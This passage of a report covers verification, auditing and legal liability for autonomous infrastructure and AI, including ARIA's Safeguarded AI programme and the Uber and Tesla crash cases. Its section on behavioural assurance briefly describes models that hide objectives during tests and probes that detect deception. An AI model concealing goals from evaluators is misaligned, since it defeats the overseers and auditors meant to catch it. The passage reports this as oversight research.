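3. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. For the verifier, improvised tests are near the bottom, and a proof short enough for people to read and check is at the top. Longer proofs can also be useful to outsiders, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them. Someone who trusts that program does not need to understand the system or the proof.

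A specification is often easier to write for infrastructure than for a general-purpose AI system. A voltage limit is a number, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simple proxy for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful system optimises for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue that tests are not enough. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theoretical understanding later helped reduce failures to less than 0.4% per decade, though materials and inspections also improved, so theory was probably not the only cause. But engineers can use theory to calculate whether a bridge will hold a load that no bridge has yet carried, which they cannot do from a record of bridges that stayed up.

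### A proof about the model, not the world

A proof covers only the world model, and the world may be too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

This is a fair way to state the guarantee, but the guaranteed probability can fall quickly over time. Suppose each step lasts a second and the model has a one-in-a-million chance, ε, of being wrong at each step. The guaranteed probability is then about 92% for one day and 7% for thirty days. The system may be much safer than that, but the proof would not show it. Someone also has to estimate ε, which for rare conditions is as hard as estimating the system's own failure rate.

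They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This answers the objection for the loss-of-control scenarios they have in mind, provided people can build or inspect such a model too. The argument is less relevant to a grid controller, which may cause a blackout because it predicts the grid badly.

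Their most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The shuttle's braking tests also assumed a dry road, but nobody had to write that down to run them. Once engineers have written an assumption down, they can monitor it. Dalrymple and colleagues want autonomous vehicles to check while driving whether the model's assumptions still hold, and to switch to a backup if they do not. The shuttle could measure its grip and slow down when the road becomes slippery.

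Monitoring works only for assumptions that someone thought of. Engineers can partly protect against missed assumptions by using a broad model, such as one that allows pedestrians to move in many different ways, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour. However, a broad model makes the system more cautious. If the model lets a pedestrian step off the kerb at any moment, the shuttle can pass people only very slowly. The objection is correct about what a proof covers, but tests have the same limitation. A proof is most dangerous when a reader takes "proved safe" to mean safe in all conditions.

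### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, explains how they have changed. ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

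In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning strand. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leader recalled thinking that ARIA would probably select no team, because many of the capabilities it wanted to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to mathematical tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and still lists balancing energy grids among its possible applications.

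Through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, ARIA is funding an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs on a large scale. The plans include a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes and neural networks, and a database that can reject theorems that lack a proof. On the programme's web page, ARIA promises to "mature the toolsuite into open, usable infrastructure", which suggests that early tools exist but are not ready for general use. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some to allocate for applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

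Ammann doubts that anyone can directly prove that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The programme is therefore interested in certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. A certificate is a quantity that plays a role in a controlled system similar to that of energy for a ball rolling in a bowl. If the ball's energy never increases and is too low to carry it over the rim, it will stay in the bowl, and nobody has to calculate its path. An AI system can search for the certificate and a small, trusted program can check it, so the AI does not have to be trustworthy.

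A regulator could check such a certificate without repeating the company's work, but would need a reason to believe that it applies to the controller in service rather than another version. Ammann lists this as an open problem, along with letting outsiders check a proof without seeing confidential information. The change of plan makes sense if AI companies will soon provide the machine learning anyway. But companies would be free not to use the better tools, whereas the hoped-for agreement on gatekeepers might have required them to.

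### What auditors learn at each level of access

Reluplex needs all of a network's parameters, so an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs cannot use it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access, including access to development records, which they call "outside-the-box" access.

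| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Finding failures | Evidence that there are no others, and the causes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | A better-directed search for failures | Most of the internal calculation |
| White-box | The whole model, with permission to retrain it | Stronger attacks and study of the internal calculation | The training data and the developers' reasons |
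| Development records | Data, code, methods and results of internal tests | Tracing faults to their source and choosing better tests | The behaviour of the finished model |

White-box access lets an auditor calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure. With black-box access, the auditor has to guess this change or estimate it from many queries. The calculation is very effective on images, whose pixels can change gradually, but harder on text, where attacks written by people can work about as well. Voltages and distances can also change gradually, so white-box access would probably be a great help in auditing a controller that reads them.

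Development records can help outsiders explain a model's errors. The Michigan researchers could measure the Epic sepsis model's errors from outside, but they needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis to explain them. Records also show auditors which tests the developer has already run, so they can run different ones. But developers who know the auditors' tests can adjust a model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw.

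*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because such access provides evidence about the particular system under audit and AI systems are easy to query repeatedly. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because a minimum need not be sufficient. For infrastructure, though, an auditor learns less from repeated queries. The auditor can't safely create many dangerous situations on a working power grid, so would have to use a simulation. The results would show how the controller responds, but they would show how the grid responds only if the simulation is accurate.

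Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest software that lets auditors run any analysis remotely without copying the model, secure rooms at the company, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. L3Harris said it had given the FAA the chance to read records at its headquarters. Secure rooms would give auditors more access than that, because they could run their own tests there. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and could benefit from wider access. Their central point holds regardless, because an auditor with the whole model can also run every black-box test.

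### Claims that tests of behaviour cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators increasingly ask for evidence that no test of behaviour can provide. They examined seven laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, and found that none gave independent auditors enough access to check every claim. They acknowledge that the comparison depends partly on their judgement of what access each claim requires, but report that other plausible judgements lead to the same overall result.

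The limits of testing are clearest for hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during a test behaves exactly like a model with no hidden objective, so a good result does not rule one out. A developer could also, in principle, hide behaviour so well that no practical test would find it.

Seth and Sankarapu limit their claim to the most serious risks. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties, such as bias or robustness to specified changes. Most properties a regulator wants to know about in a grid controller or a shuttle are narrow ones. But Seth and Sankarapu's reasoning still applies when a tester has missed a condition, such as the rare grid state described earlier, even if nobody is hiding anything.

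Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and that auditors also examine models from the inside. One method is a probe, a simple statistical model that detects signs of deception in a network's internal calculations. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. However, if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap left by behavioural evidence.

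The AI Act's rules on human oversight require that overseers of a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the rules do not define how faithful an explanation must be or how to verify it. A company could satisfy a loose reading of the rules with a picture that highlights the inputs that seem to matter most, even if the picture misrepresents the network's calculation. If a regulator instead required a fixed limit on the controller's actions, it could check the guard that enforces the limit without any explanation of the network.

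## Who pays when autonomous infrastructure causes harm

A verified guard makes accidents less likely, but when one happens, a court or an insurer has to decide who pays. An injured person who claims negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm. Under product liability, manufacturers are liable for harm caused by their defective products. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the defendant was careless.

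European product liability is strict, but an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective. If a lift falls because of a brake flaw that careful inspectors missed, the manufacturer might defeat a negligence claim by showing that it inspected the brake properly, but still have to pay under strict liability because the brake was defective.

### Who was to blame for the Uber crash?

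In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning in use create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that it is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can fully do this, so nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm. Critics reply that whoever chose to put an unpredictable machine on the road can be blamed for that choice. Matthias was writing about moral blame, but strict liability can make a company pay without settling whether anyone deserves blame.

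When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible, even if each understood their own part. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980, and it doesn't depend on learning machines.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that when an automated system causes harm, blame often falls on the human nearest to it, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and its manufacturer, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

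On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car, which used machine learning to recognise objects, was driving itself with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB found that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost track of her path each time it reclassified her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. They had also programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in braking system.

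Vasquez looked at her phone for much of the drive. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety management, its supervision of safety drivers and Arizona's oversight. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019, a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted its employee, Vasquez, for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 Vasquez, the only party held criminally responsible, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

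Matthias's responsibility gap explains little here, because the braking delay and the failure to account for jaywalking pedestrians were design decisions that people could have questioned beforehand. The problem of many hands fits much better. Elish's moral crumple zone fits too, although Vasquez did fail to do her job. But Bainbridge had warned that people do this kind of job badly, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed her lapse.

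Punishing Vasquez could not correct the software. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) similarly argues that human operators act knowing a bad decision may damage their careers, while an AI agent has no career to protect. Liability can affect the agent's actions only if the organisation that deploys it limits its authority and keeps records before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, DeBardeleben argues, liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact".

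### A third of the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot uses machine learning to help steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

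In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation covers only Tesla's share, so the jury put the total losses at about $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. When several parties contribute to a harm, a civil jury can therefore assign each a percentage of the responsibility, which a criminal court cannot do.

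The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Florida courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which business and insurance groups filed in support of Tesla, objects that none of these features was customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by what was known when it was made.

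That objection is only partly convincing. General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped freeways and used a camera to watch the driver. The NTSB had also urged Tesla that year to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The brief's argument about causation is stronger. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's safety functions, and a driver who does that while looking for a phone could have the same crash without Autopilot. The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

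The plaintiffs' lawyers had struggled to get some of their evidence. The car had sent data to Tesla shortly after the crash, but Tesla said it could not find the data. An expert working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking that court to set the verdict aside, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

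Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still have only a third of the fault. Florida's attorney general asked the court to throw out the whole judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million.

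### Software as a product in European law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It counts software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. A company that makes a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company could not avoid liability by arguing that it never sells its cars.

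Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after it sold the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An update does not by itself prove that the previous version was defective, so a company can fix a problem without conceding every earlier claim. A Florida court would judge a 2019 car by what was known in 2019, whereas a court applying the directive would judge it as of when it left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale if the car still receives updates.

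An injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what it has. The court may require the company to compile the evidence in a form that people can understand, but has to protect trade secrets. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, with help from several presumptions:

- The product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
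- The defect caused the damage if it typically causes damage of that kind.
- Either or both are true if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. They add that, to show that proof is difficult, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of the presumptions.

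These rules give companies a reason to hand over records, which they lacked in many of the earlier cases. They also help in some cases where records never existed, because the court presumes that a product was defective if it cannot log its operation as the law requires. But where no law requires a log, as may be true of an old relay, the company may have no records to disclose.

The most important remaining defence, "development risk", frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Companies may argue that this covers rare faults in learned systems, since no practical amount of testing would find some of them. But the recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The defence also depends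 on whether the defect was discoverable, not on whether the manufacturer could afford the testing, and courts will have to decide how far that distinction goes. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

The injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation, but another person's fault cannot. In a case like Benavides, the manufacturer of a defective car could owe the victims their full losses instead of a third, and would have to recover the other two-thirds from the driver, if national law allowed it. A contract cannot limit the liability either, so a cap like the $200 one in Doctronic's terms would not bind an injured patient.

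#### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by a day (European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024)). Member states had until 9 December to write it into national law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law in October. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

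The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company until it becomes national law. Courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and someone who loses out may be able to sue the state, but both routes are slower and less certain than a claim under a national law. Even where the new law is in place, the old one still covers products sold earlier, so both will apply for about ten years (Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)).

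Germany's rules on evidence go further than the directive's. German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and from the authorities that monitor product safety, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a manufacturer has given its test results to an authority, an injured person might now get them from that authority. But third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and refusing does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

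In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to obtain evidence and prove causation when they claimed that someone else's fault had led an AI system to harm them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. The product liability directive only partly fills the gap, because it mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A patient who blames a hospital for ignoring a faulty alarm, or a passenger who blames a bus company for bad maintenance, still depends on national negligence or contract law.

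### Britain's answer to the moral crumple zone

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from the person in the driving seat to a company, usually the vehicle's manufacturer or software developer. This "authorised self-driving entity" must accept that responsibility before the vehicle can legally drive itself. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver Waymo compares its cars with. Officials can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime.

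While the vehicle drives itself, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driving seat with an offence arising from how it drives. That person still has to take over if the vehicle signals them to do so with enough notice. Vehicles with nobody in charge on board, such as driverless buses, need a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

The immunity would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Uber's car was a prototype that needed supervision, and Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the law would have treated both people as drivers. The Act removes the moral crumple zone only for vehicles that officials have authorised to drive themselves. For vehicles that still need supervision, it restricts advertising that could make drivers think otherwise, which was part of the dispute about the name "Autopilot".

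An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. The insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim first, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The government expects to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it said it would bring forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026.

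### A bus hits a cyclist after an update

Suppose a driverless bus pulls out from a stop and hits a cyclist. She breaks her leg, and her lost earnings and care costs come to 60,000 pounds or euros. A week earlier, the manufacturer had installed an update that makes the bus misjudge the speed of bicycles. The software developer had tested the update in 50,000 simulated departures without a collision. The bus went on sale in 2028, when the directive was part of national law and the British Act was fully in force.

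| | Negligence | EU directive | British rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes her compensation | Any company that was careless | The manufacturer and the developer, each for the full amount | The bus's insurer |
| What she has to prove | That a careful company would have acted differently, which would have prevented the injury | A defect and its link to the injury, with help from the presumptions | That the bus caused the accident while driving itself |
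| How the update affects her claim | She has to show that someone tested or installed it carelessly | The manufacturer cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale | Hardly at all |

A negligence claim would depend largely on whether 50,000 simulations were enough. By the zero-failure bound, the result is compatible with up to 6 collisions in every 100,000 similar departures. A city whose buses pull out past cyclists 100,000 times a month could have up to six such collisions a month, and a court might decide that a careful company would have tested more. Or it might accept the tests as normal practice, and the cyclist would get nothing even though everyone agreed that the update had caused the crash. If a human driver had carelessly pulled out, the bus company would have had to pay for its employee's mistake. The cyclist can't claim on that basis when software is driving, because software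 is not an employee.

Under the directive, the cyclist does not need to show that the tests were careless. The development-risk defence would probably fail, since a test with bicycles at realistic speeds could have revealed the fault. Her position would be weaker if the bus had gone on sale in 2025, because the old rules would generally apply unless the update changed the bus so much that the law treated it as a new product. Normally, the update would have to increase the danger and change the bus's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee.

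The British rules are the simplest for the cyclist, who doesn't need to know there was an update. Her claim is paid by the insurer even if the bus company failed to install a safety-critical update, though the insurer could then try to recover the money from the company. If she was 25% at fault because she had no lights, she would receive £45,000 instead of £60,000.

But the insurer, instead of the cyclist, now has the difficult task of establishing why the bus pulled out, though unlike most cyclists it can afford experts to help. British product liability law dates from 1987, and the manufacturer could argue that the bus had no defect when it was sold. It is also unclear whether an update by itself counts as a product. The Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains, but it expects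 to publish its final report only in late 2027. Until Parliament changes the law, the insurer might have to prove negligence or rely on a contract.

### A restaurant after a blackout

These rules don't cover most losses from a blackout. Suppose an electricity failure costs a restaurant €1,500 for a freezer that high voltage destroyed, €2,000 for spoiled food and €4,000 in lost sales. The restaurant could recover none of this under the EU directive, which allows only natural persons to claim, excludes property used exclusively for business, and doesn't cover financial loss alone.

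A household might have a better chance of compensation. The directive counts electricity as a product, as the old one did, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a French distribution company was a producer because it changed the voltage. A family whose router burned out might therefore claim that the electricity was defective. The new rules also drop the old €500 threshold for property damage, which would have excluded most single appliances. A claim over a power cut is much harder, because the family would have to argue that electricity it never received was defective.

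English negligence law allows claims from businesses but treats physical damage differently from other losses. In *Spartan Steel* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on it. It could not recover £1,767 in profit on four more melts that the power cut prevented, because that loss did not result from physical damage to its property. By the same reasoning, the restaurant might recover the cost of the freezer and the food, but probably not most of the lost sales.

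The usual defence of this rule is that one careless act, such as cutting a cable, can interrupt thousands of businesses, and that each business can insure itself more cheaply than the person responsible could insure them all. That argument is weaker when the defendant runs the whole grid and knows that an outage will affect everyone. Insurance also may not help much. A policy that pays only after the first 24 hours would have paid nothing for the Iberian blackout, which lasted up to 16 hours.

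Spanish law is less strict about lost profits, but a business there generally still has to prove that a particular company's fault caused its loss. Because the grid operator and the power companies blame each other, proving this could cost a restaurant far more than €7,500.

### When a court assumes the computer was right

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which favours whoever relies on the computer. From 1999 to 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in British post offices were convicted in cases that used data from Horizon, a conventional, non-autonomous accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon showed money missing from branches, and prosecutors treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting.

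A 1984 English law required anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission advised that it was burdensome and served little purpose. The accused then had to produce some evidence that Horizon was unreliable, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its errors. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

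The same presumption could affect a driver who says that a car accelerated by itself when its log shows a foot on the pedal. The log may well be right, but only the manufacturer can easily check it. The EU directive counts missing evidence against the company that should have it, whereas the English presumption counted it against the people who could not see the records. Presuming that a system is defective would also be wrong in criminal cases, because most computers work. It would be enough to require the party that relies on a complex system to disclose its known faults and show that it was reliable at the time.

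In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. It suggested excluding routine material, such as text messages and breath tests, from any reform so that lawyers would not have to prove that every phone was reliable. That seems sensible, although a breath-testing device can also have a fault that its user cannot see.

### Insurance, a single liable operator, or a fund

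Strict liability does little for victims if the company cannot pay. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, compulsory insurance, and a limit of €2 million on compensation for death or injury. The Commission's later proposals did not include compulsory insurance for AI. Most vehicles must already be insured, but a company that supplies software to power plants might not have to be.

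Compulsory insurance could add an outside checker. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to ask for test results and can refuse to cover a system without them. This works best for robotaxis, which cause enough small crashes for an insurer to learn from. Grid controllers seldom fail, so insurers have almost no record to base a price on.

Shared software makes insurance even harder to price. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buses, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a €100,000 claim. If the buses fail independently, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, or €10 million, and the total will rarely exceed €13 million. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of a software update that makes every bus cause a claim. The expected cost is still €10 million a year, but on average the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion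 in the other. Insurers would need far more capital in the second case, and might limit their cover or ask the state to share the loss.

Nuclear law deals with very large losses by directing all claims to one company. Under international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, must carry insurance, and usually has its liability capped. Victims cannot sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. The EU directive leaves nuclear accidents to these conventions where they apply.

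If the same system had applied to Spain's grid, customers would have known on the first day whom to claim from, and Red Eléctrica would have had to pay without waiting for the regulator to finish some fifty cases. But paying just €20 to each of the 50 million people affected would cost €1 billion, and customers would eventually cover part of that through their bills if the operator passed on its costs. Directing all claims to one company also protects careless suppliers. A power station with a wrong relay setting would have less reason to correct it unless the grid operator could recover money from the station afterwards. The nuclear conventions allow such recovery only in narrow circumstances, so a version for power grids would have to be stricter with suppliers.

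A no-fault fund pays injured people regardless of who caused the harm. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in return largely prevents people from suing for compensation. The EU directive allows national funds for people who cannot get compensation from anyone else, preferably not financed with public money. At a German parliamentary hearing in April 2026, the consumer association vzbv suggested a fund modelled on the one that protects travellers when a tour operator goes bankrupt, if experience shows one is needed (Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026)).

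A fund would help the cyclist quickly, and could cover harm that nobody can explain. But if every company pays the same levy per bus, careful companies subsidise careless ones. The levy could instead depend on each company's record, although when failures are rare, that record is weak evidence of how careful a company is. A fund that replaced lawsuits could also lose the evidence they produce. The missing Tesla data was found because two families' lawyers had a reason to keep looking.

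Companies object to stronger liability in general. The Chamber of Commerce calls verdicts like the one against Tesla an "innovation tax" and warns that manufacturers will leave out helpful features to avoid lawsuits. Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, saying liability encourages companies to develop safer products. In Europe, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the Commission to clarify the directive's presumptions. A German industry representative told the Bundestag that the national law could raise prices.

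Whether liability helps or hinders the spread of autonomous systems probably depends on how predictable it is. A company can budget for a bus injury that costs €60,000, but it is much harder to plan for punitive damages that might be $200 million or nothing. That difficulty is a better argument for limiting punitive damages than for making injured people bear their own losses. Waymo has kept expanding despite the risk of such verdicts, so liability has evidently not stopped robotaxis, though nobody knows whether they would have spread faster without it.

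A fund can pay quickly and still find out what went wrong. Legal 500 mentions public health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France that pay consumers' claims and then seek the money from manufacturers. A fund for autonomous transport could do the same. The cyclist would get her €60,000 within weeks, and the fund would have the money and legal standing to demand the manufacturer's test records.
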